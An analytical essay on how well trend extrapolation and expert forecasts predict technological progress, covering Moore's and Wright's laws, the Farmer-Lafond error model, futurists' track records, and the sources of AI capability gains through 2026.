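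People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes how it became a driving principle of the industry and set the pace that engineers had to meet. Moore suggested in 2003 that the law had led chip companies to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors.

Competition can enforce a pace even without a published plan. Around 1980, American companies tried to build techniques meant for the following generation into their 64-kilobit memory chips (DRAM), and unforeseen problems delayed them. Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and had three quarters of the world DRAM market by 1983. In earlier years, a delay at a few American companies might have postponed the whole generation, but now Japanese rivals were ready to take their customers. The episode also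 shows that a shared pace can discourage companies from going faster, since the American companies lost sales by trying to get ahead.

The number of components on a chip had been rising rapidly for about thirty years when the US industry wrote its first national roadmap in the early 1990s, so shared targets can't have started the trend, though they may have helped keep it steady. Targets also can't sustain a trend by themselves. The industry planned around the 2001 roadmap's targets for half-pitch, clock speed and wafer size, but came close only on half-pitch.

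Some of the apparent success of Moore's law also comes from its vagueness. Sood and colleagues point out that people quote doubling times of both 12 and 18 months. Over ten years, the first implies growth of about 1,000-fold and the second about 100-fold. DRAM density actually doubled about every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, or only about 25-fold per decade. A company can't plan around a law with three different rates, so a forecast can be self-fulfilling only if it gives definite numbers and dates. Shared targets should matter most where many suppliers have to coordinate and the next step is difficult but possible.

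### How the causes fit the cases

The table shows which causes were present in five of the cases. "Partly" means that the cause was present but weak or disputable.

| Trend | Several open routes | Many small gains | Strong demand | Shared target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continued |
| Cost of sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Continued |
| Price of batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Continued |
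| Clock speed | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| Air speed | Partly | Partly | No | No | Stopped |

Clock speed is the most informative row because its trend ended despite strong demand and a shared target. Air speed suggests that demand matters too, since rocket planes offered a way to fly faster but few customers would pay for it. But the first column is much easier to fill in with hindsight. In 2001 the chip industry's own list of options did not include immersion, so a careful forecaster might have put "No" for half-pitch. Five cases are also too few to show which cause matters most.

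### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil combines several of these causes in one theory. He calls a basic method of solving a problem a "paradigm" and argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve. When one method reaches its limits, a new one takes over, and the successive S-curves join into a single exponential. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he illustrates this with the vacuum tubes used in early electronic computers. Engineers shrank the tubes until they could make them no smaller, then switched to transistors, which work in a completely different way. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

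The theory needs a reason for the next paradigm to arrive, and Kurzweil's is feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, and as computers improve, people spend more on them. In his mathematical model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = a × W and dW/dt = b × V.

Together these give dW/dt = ab × W, which is exponential growth. He then assumes that spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself increases.

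S-curves and paradigm shifts do not appear anywhere in these equations. The model assumes that more knowledge always brings a proportional gain in power, so it assumes that engineers will find a replacement whenever they need one. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If power grows only with the square root of knowledge, so that V = a√W, then

dV/dt = (a / 2√W) × b × a√W = a²b / 2.

This is constant, so power grows by the same amount each year and takes longer and longer to double. Kurzweil considers the proportional assumption conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects. A critic could reply that easy improvements tend to come first. Which view is right depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and the equations cannot determine that.

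Kurzweil's historical evidence is four successful handovers between five paradigms. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a short run of successes adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives 5/6, or 83%, for the next handover. At that rate, the chance of three more in a row is 58%. Even this may be too high, since people study computing because it kept improving. Successive paradigms have not kept up a constant pace either. The doubling times in Kurzweil's own data changed over the century, and AI chips have recently improved much more slowly than he predicted.

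Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth can't continue forever, but he thinks computing will not approach the physical limits this century. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, is much less confident that trends continue until they reach such limits. Aircraft speeds stopped rising far below any absolute limit, which supports Aaronson's doubts.

### Why forecasters may overrate visible bottlenecks

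Lizka Vaintrob, who writes about forecasting and AI, makes a more modest argument that does not require a law of history. Someone points to a rising curve and names what is driving it. Sceptics reply that this driver has a limit, and they are often right. But then something unexpected takes over from that driver, and the trend people cared about continues roughly as naively forecast.

Vaintrob argues that a trend can outlast the technology expected to sustain it because trends depend on more than the drivers people can name. They also depend on wider forces, such as the rewards for finding another way to make progress. Forecasters struggle to list everything that contributes to a trend, and find it even harder to imagine methods that nobody has invented. They may also measure progress in ways that include assumptions about how it has to happen. Vaintrob concludes that a simple extrapolation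 deserves some weight even when the best available explanation of the drivers suggests a slowdown.

Eric Drexler makes a similar point about AI adoption in *The Bypass Principle*, writing that existing obstacles are "concrete and obvious in a way that alternatives are not". For example, a company that automates 90% of the work in a production system could get about ten times as much output from the same human effort without automating the remaining 10%.

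This bias could be large. If there are five routes with a 30% chance each but a forecaster sees only two, the formula for parallel routes gives a 51% chance of success instead of 83%. The forecaster could correct for this by adding a few unknown routes, but nobody can count routes that nobody has thought of, and someone who always assumes there are more could defend any trend indefinitely. The assumption is more reasonable in a field where unlisted solutions have turned up before, as they did in chip printing.

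### What if the next S-curve is late?

The main objection to both arguments is that even if a new method always arrives eventually, it may not arrive when the old one stops improving. A series of S-curves can therefore have long flat stretches. Sood and Tellis describe, for example, how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead with a large improvement after almost 20 years.

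Moore's law may have had a flat stretch too. Moore's 1975 chart has no points between 1965 and 1968. He later explained that few products in those years came close to what manufacturers could have built. He was plotting the limit of what was practical, so leaving out those years' products made sense, but a chart of the chips people could buy would have looked less regular.

Critics of Vaintrob's argument also cite the "AI winters", usually dated to 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and interest collapsed. A defender can reply that chess programs kept getting stronger through both, because faster hardware kept raising the standard of play. But progress did not continue on every goal that AI researchers had at the time. Whether a trend continued depends on what is measured, as it did with the lamps, where the best lamp on sale could keep improving while one type did not.

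Incentives and shared targets are a better answer, because they make the timing less of a coincidence. Companies can see a limit coming and start work on a replacement years ahead. If the replacement is late, they can often extend the old method at a higher cost, as chipmakers did while they waited for EUV. This works only if the old method can be extended until the replacement is ready.

Critics also ask which trends Vaintrob's claim covers. In 2009, someone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth would have been badly wrong, because output did not regain its 2008 level until about 2017. World population looks exponential on a chart that begins in the year 1000, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and the population has since grown by roughly a billion every 12 years. Vaintrob accepts that some quantities level off and does not claim growth will be exactly exponential. That makes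 the argument easier to defend but less useful, because almost everyone agrees that a past trend deserves some weight and the dispute is over how much.

Extrapolation can still be useful when there are gaps between methods. Suppose each method doubles a quantity every two years for ten years, followed by five years without growth before the next method arrives. The quantity doubles five times in 15 years, so its average doubling time is three years. A forecaster who measures the trend over several of these cycles will get the long-run rate about right, because the data include the waits. With data from only one method, the forecaster would find a doubling time of two years. A steady trend is therefore better evidence about the future if it has already continued through a change of mechanism.

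## How accurate are extrapolations and expert forecasts across many technologies?

Individual cases can explain why a trend continues without the mechanism forecasters expected, but they can't show how much to trust an ordinary trend. To find out, researchers have tested forecasts for dozens of technologies, including many less famous ones, such as beer brewing and PVC production.

### Six formulas for falling costs

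Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data on 62 technologies, covering between 10 and 39 years each. They tested six formulas by "hindcasting". For each past year, they fitted a formula to the earlier data only and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Three of the formulas use a single variable:

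- **Moore's law**, in its general form, has cost falling by a fixed percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.
- **Goddard's law** uses only the current year's production, so it attributes lower costs to economies of scale.

The other three formulas were a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two formulas with two variables each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. One of the two-variable formulas, which combined time with total production, matched past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. A formula with more variables can fit chance patterns in the data that won't recur.

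Moore's and Wright's laws gave similar results because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls at a rate m and total production grows at a rate g, then

cost ∝ e^(−mt) and production ∝ e^(gt), so cost ∝ production^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law. For example, if cost falls 10% a year and production grows 30% a year, each doubling of production cuts cost by about 24%. The two laws give very different accounts of why costs fall. Moore's makes progress depend on time alone, while people often read Wright's as learning by doing. But they make nearly the same forecasts, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

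Wright's law also had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave it the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The forecasts should diverge once production stops growing exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, but $12 to $15 using Wright's law and plausible scenarios of slower production growth.

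According to Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors also grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Using solar data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

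### How wide should the range be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large these errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The drift μ is the average change per year, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock has a permanent effect. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels more expensive this year, forecast prices fall from the new, higher level without first returning to the old trend line. The forecast for τ years ahead is therefore today's cost plus τ times the average yearly change over the past m years.

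The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add up, contributing K²τ to the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation). The estimate of the drift is also imperfect, with a variance of K²/m. Since the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, this contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

With five years of past changes, the bracket for a ten-year forecast is 10 + 20 = 30. With 33 years it is 10 + 3 = 13, which reduces the typical error by about a third. More past data can't bring the bracket below 10, because that part comes from future shocks.

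Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data each. Errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Good years tend to follow good years, and bad years follow bad ones, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. The researchers added a parameter θ for this effect and found that 0.63 matched the errors well:

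variance = K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ].

Consider a technology whose cost falls about 10% a year, with K = 0.15 and 33 years of past changes. These are the values Farmer and Lafond used for solar panels in 2013. For a ten-year forecast, the square bracket is 2.62 × 13.03 − 1.26 = 32.9, so the variance is

0.0225 / 1.397 × 32.9 ≈ 0.53,

and the standard deviation is 0.73. The middle forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's cost. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying by about 4.2. The table gives the results for three horizons.

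| Years ahead | Middle forecast (share of today's cost) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 24% to 153% |
| 10 | 37% | 9% to 153% |
| 20 | 14% | 1.4% to 130% |

Even after three decades of falling costs, the technology has about a one in twelve chance of costing more in ten years than it does today. One standard deviation of the ten-year forecast error equals about seven years of progress.

Solar panels had an unusually erratic history. Across the 53 technologies, K, which measures how erratic progress is, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. That gives a K of roughly 0.10 for a technology improving by 10% a year, and a ten-year range of 15% to 92% of today's cost, which is narrower than the range for solar panels. Since faster technologies are also more erratic, the typical error measured in years of progress depends little on how fast they improve. For a ten-year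 forecast based on 33 years of data, that error is four or five years.

The middle solar forecast was that the cost of panels would fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical 2023 cost of $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. Costs were therefore about two and a half years ahead of the middle forecast, but well within the forecast range.

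Farmer and Lafond made their forecasts "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". Their data include sudden changes of trend, but these were not common or large enough to make extrapolation useless. However, the sample favours success, because they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

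### Experts against the trend

Experts might forecast better than extrapolations do, since they know about new designs that are not yet in the price data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists for a likely cost and a range. The extrapolations used versions of Moore's and Wright's laws and only the data available when each forecast began.

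The extrapolations' middle forecasts were closer to the real cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the research centres involved. The extrapolations' 90% ranges were also much more likely to contain the real cost. The experts' ranges tended to be narrower, which suggests overconfidence.

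Both methods produced forecasts that were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results are not fully independent. The forecasts covered ten years at most, and the researchers warn against concluding that extrapolation is better in general.

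Wind power shows how badly extrapolation and expert forecasts can both do when a trend speeds up. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading specialists, whose middle forecast was that costs would fall 24% to 30% by 2030. Within about five years, according to Berkeley Lab, costs were lower than the experts' "low cost" estimates, which they had given only a 10% chance. Extrapolating the long-run trend would have missed this too, because onshore costs were falling two to four times as fast with each doubling of capacity as they had in the long run. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were half what they had been in 2015.

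Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. So a forecaster can't correct expert opinion simply by assuming faster progress.

Experts may do better when asked about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. Researchers then use data on other technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost decline. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is promising, but the check covered only three technologies, all with well-known histories.

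More detailed data doesn't necessarily improve forecasts either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models that predicted which technical capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about each capability's past record, and another added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. Each made 2,393 predictions. In most years, the larger model was worse at ranking capabilities by how likely they were to advance, and its more confident predictions were right less often than their probabilities implied.

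### Predictions of specific inventions

Lists of predicted inventions have a more mixed record. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

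About 45% of the predictions passed. For computers and communication the figure was about 80%, but in each of the other eight fields it was 50% or less. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because steady improvements in its underlying components were already visible in 1967.

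Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90% to 95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he acknowledges that their intentions are hard to interpret. He also notes that there are no other experts' forecasts from the time to compare with, and that some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were too vague to judge consistently.

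Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sets of forecasts made between 1991 and 2000, one of them in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about information technologies (sensing, command and cyber) averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since 36 of the 38 information statements scored at least 0.5, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones.

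Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the forecasters. The nine statements about weapons fired at visible targets include a prediction that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms and another that an aircraft will carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. Another pair conflicts in a similar way over electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair can be right, so this category, which scored 0.50, could not have scored much above 0.78.

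The scoring was also generous. A technology counted if a prototype had passed its tests anywhere in the world or a company offered it for sale, even if no army used it. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. In that study, an event predicted 20 years ahead had to occur between 14 and 26 years after the forecast, while Kott and Perconti would count one that happened after 5 years. But they made some forecasts harder to satisfy by removing the caveats, so a statement that something might be possible became a prediction that it would exist.

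Accuracy figures are easier to interpret with a baseline. Kott and Perconti describe 18 scenarios about mental health care, written in 1981. Researchers predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

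### Luu's comparison of futurists

To learn which methods of prediction work, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid picking people whose results were already familiar, and personally graded the predictions that were old enough to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Other futurists' predictions were too vague or too distant to score. According to Luu, Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

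Because nobody on the list did well, Luu added people remembered for better predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, while poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything.

The comparison can't establish this firmly. Luu chose the second group because they had been accurate, so they were bound to score higher, as Luu partly acknowledges. Only one person graded the predictions, and volunteers who graded other lists of Kurzweil's predictions gave him much higher marks. Scoring by percentage correct also favors cautious forecasters. Caplan mostly bet against bold claims, and someone who always bets that nothing dramatic will happen can score very well without foreseeing any important change.

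Luu's criticism of extrapolation is more useful than the scores. According to Luu, chip engineers around 2000 widely expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and even undergraduate courses covered the problem. Luu argues that Kurzweil missed the problem because he looked at the curve's shape and not at the mechanism.

This does not contradict Farmer and Lafond, who forecast costs without any knowledge of mechanisms, because the two kinds of extrapolation were very different. Farmer and Lafond continued a measured rate for a single product and gave a range. Kurzweil often assumed that growth would accelerate, and he applied that assumption far beyond computing. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual annual increase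 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Continuing the measured trend would have given a much better forecast.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures how often forecasters got the quantity right and the mechanism wrong. The cost studies don't record how anyone expected costs to fall, and the studies of inventions don't record whether something else did the same job. For instance, a database of battery prices would show that prices fell steadily, but not that JCESR's researchers had expected the fall to depend on new kinds of battery.

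Some existing forecasts could be separated into quantities and mechanisms. One of the best-rated predictions in *The Year 2000* was cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The judges gave a single rating to the result and the three possible mechanisms together. Kott and Perconti found that a forecast might refer to a component, a complete system or an ability that any of several systems could provide, and that their assessors often had to guess which.

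A better dataset would have one row for each forecast. The table shows what a row might contain, using the JCESR battery programme as an example.

| Information needed | Entry for the battery programme |
|---|---|
| Quantity, value and date | Prototypes by 2017 that would cost under $100 per kilowatt-hour in mass production |
| Trend estimated at the time | Lithium-ion getting 5% cheaper each year |
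| Expected mechanism | Chemistries beyond lithium-ion |
| Required or illustrative? | Required |
| What happened to the quantity | Electric-car packs fell below $100 in 2024 |
| What happened to the mechanism | No new chemistry displaced lithium-ion |
| What produced the result | Cheaper lithium-ion batteries |
| Forecaster's influence | Funded the new chemistries |

Researchers could avoid favouring famous cases by taking every industry roadmap and government research programme published in certain years. One group would classify the mechanisms as required or illustrative without knowing what happened, and another would judge the outcomes. The dataset would also need to include important technologies that no forecaster mentioned. Kott and Perconti consider their omission a serious gap in their own study.

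The most useful study would compare forecasts whose required mechanism arrived with those whose mechanism failed. If the quantity reached its target 70% of the time when the mechanism arrived but only 30% of the time when it failed, forecasters would have good reason to study mechanisms closely. If the two figures were about equal, studying the mechanism would add little to what the trend already showed. With 100 forecasts in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points, and larger in practice because forecasts from the same industry tend to succeed or fail together.

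Part of this dataset may soon come from a programme, described in Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer*, to collect public data on how technologies change, including how quickly AI improves and spreads. The programme could supply the outcomes, but researchers would still have to search old reports to find out what forecasters expected to cause them.

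## Has recent AI progress come from the sources forecasters named?

AI forecasters in 2024 and 2025 named most of the right sources of progress. As they expected, companies used more computing power, found better algorithms and got more out of the models they had trained. But AI improved faster than most of them expected, and larger training runs seem to have contributed less than many forecasters assumed. Outsiders can't tell how much less because the leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

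### How companies improve a model

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over and over in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common approximation for pretraining is

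training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a 600-billion-parameter model on 28 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations.

The second stage relies heavily on *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. Companies have used it to train "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer and use more computing on each question. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

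*Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that reach the same performance with less training compute. For example, researchers might choose more useful training text, or design a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Why a capability trend can't reveal its cause

If methods become three times as efficient, a company gets the same benefit as if it had three times as much compute and its old methods. Forecasters therefore multiply the two into a single quantity, effective compute:

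effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold in a year. The growth could come from very different combinations:

| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Total | Compute's share of the growth | Total if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 56% | 3× |
| 2× | 6× | 12× | 28% | 6× |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, where the factors' contributions add together. Both rows produce the same capability trend, so forecasters can't tell them apart with any amount of benchmark data. The difference matters because the trend would slow much more in the first row if companies ran out of chips or money.

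Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress much as Moore estimated "cleverness" in 1975, by subtracting what extra compute can explain from the total improvement and attributing the rest to better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the prices of open models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure, about sixfold. They combined many benchmarks into one capability score and then, as Epoch AI explains, used data on training compute to statistically separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

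That last step depends on knowing how much compute each model used, which outsiders mostly have to guess for the leading models. Suppose effective compute grows 144-fold in two years, and researchers believe that training compute grew 16-fold. They will credit algorithms with a ninefold gain, or threefold a year. If training compute really grew only fourfold, the gain from algorithms was 36-fold, or sixfold a year. If estimates of training compute are off by the same factor every year, the error cancels out of the growth rate, but if they are too high by a growing factor, algorithmic progress looks slower than it is.

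The two sources also interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that adopts the design while scaling up gets the fourfold gain only because it did both, so whether to credit the gain to the algorithm or to the extra compute is partly a matter of convention.

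### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast that named its drivers is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, or tenfold together. His third source was "unhobbling", which meant removing whatever stops a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or letting it think for longer. On this basis he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Compute was close to a required mechanism in his argument, since he expected progress to slow in the 2030s once companies could no longer keep multiplying their spending.

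Epoch AI made narrower forecasts. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that supplies of electricity, chips and data would probably let this continue until 2030, when a single run could use 2×10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. This count matters to regulators because some AI laws apply only above a certain amount of compute. Both forecasts are about compute, and the mechanism in both is investment in larger clusters of chips. They can be used to predict what the models can do only if one also assumes that more compute makes better models.

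Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs too. In early 2025 the company told the researcher Ethan Mollick that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It added that future models would be "much bigger", according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

METR's time-horizon trend includes no explanation of what drives it. When METR published it in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

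| Forecast | Quantity | Expected driver | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Compute, algorithms and unhobbling | One year left; all three contributed, in unknown proportions |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2024 | Largest training run grows 4× a year | Investment in chips and power | Spending grew 3× to 4× a year at two leading companies; size of the largest runs unpublished |
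| Epoch AI, 2025 | About ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026 | Investment in chips and power | No reliable count; most Claude models of 2026 were below the line |
| METR, 2025 | Time horizon doubles every 7 months | None | Doubled faster |

Aschenbrenner's forecast is still open, but OpenAI has reported some progress towards it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

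### Progress ran ahead of the trend

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's original trend predicted. When METR published the trend, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to about two hours by November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured that model at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure its researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's podcast interview *47* (2026). The 12-hour model of early 2026 was further ahead of the trend, which predicted little more than two and a half hours. Even the bottom of METR's error range for that model, 5.3 hours, was twice the prediction. At the old rate, models would have reached 12 hours about 15 months later. METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which may account for a small part of the difference.

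The original paper mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported that estimate. The same post puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months, so the estimate METR mentioned in passing was a better forecast than its headline trend. Growth at the recent rate is roughly tenfold per year, compared with 3.3-fold on the original trend.

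The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a broader test because it combines many benchmarks. It uses a model from educational testing, in which the expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

The slope s describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Because models are tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks, the researchers can estimate every C and D together and place old and new models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.

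According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Starting from o1-mini's 137 in September 2024, the faster rate would give about 167 in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the record that month was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is half a year ahead of the faster trend. At 6 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score would not have reached 174 until late 2031.

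The companies' unreleased models are probably further ahead. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

People's forecasts were also mostly too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at general forecasting, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would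 score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

The revenue forecast was only about half a year late, but the FrontierMath forecast was wrong about whether models would fail most of the problems or solve nearly all of them. Such large errors are easy to make when forecasting benchmarks because scores follow an S-curve. In the ECI's formula, a model's score rises quickly from low to high once its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, so a modest error about capability can lead to a huge error about the score.

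### Two years with little gain from pretraining

Until late 2026, outsiders had few data on how much each stage of training contributed. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of the company's pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability p the model gave to each correct next token, and average the negative logarithms:

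loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's own codebase. A lower loss means better predictions, and a loss of 0.91 means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

The loss then barely changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger TheZvi (2026) observes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

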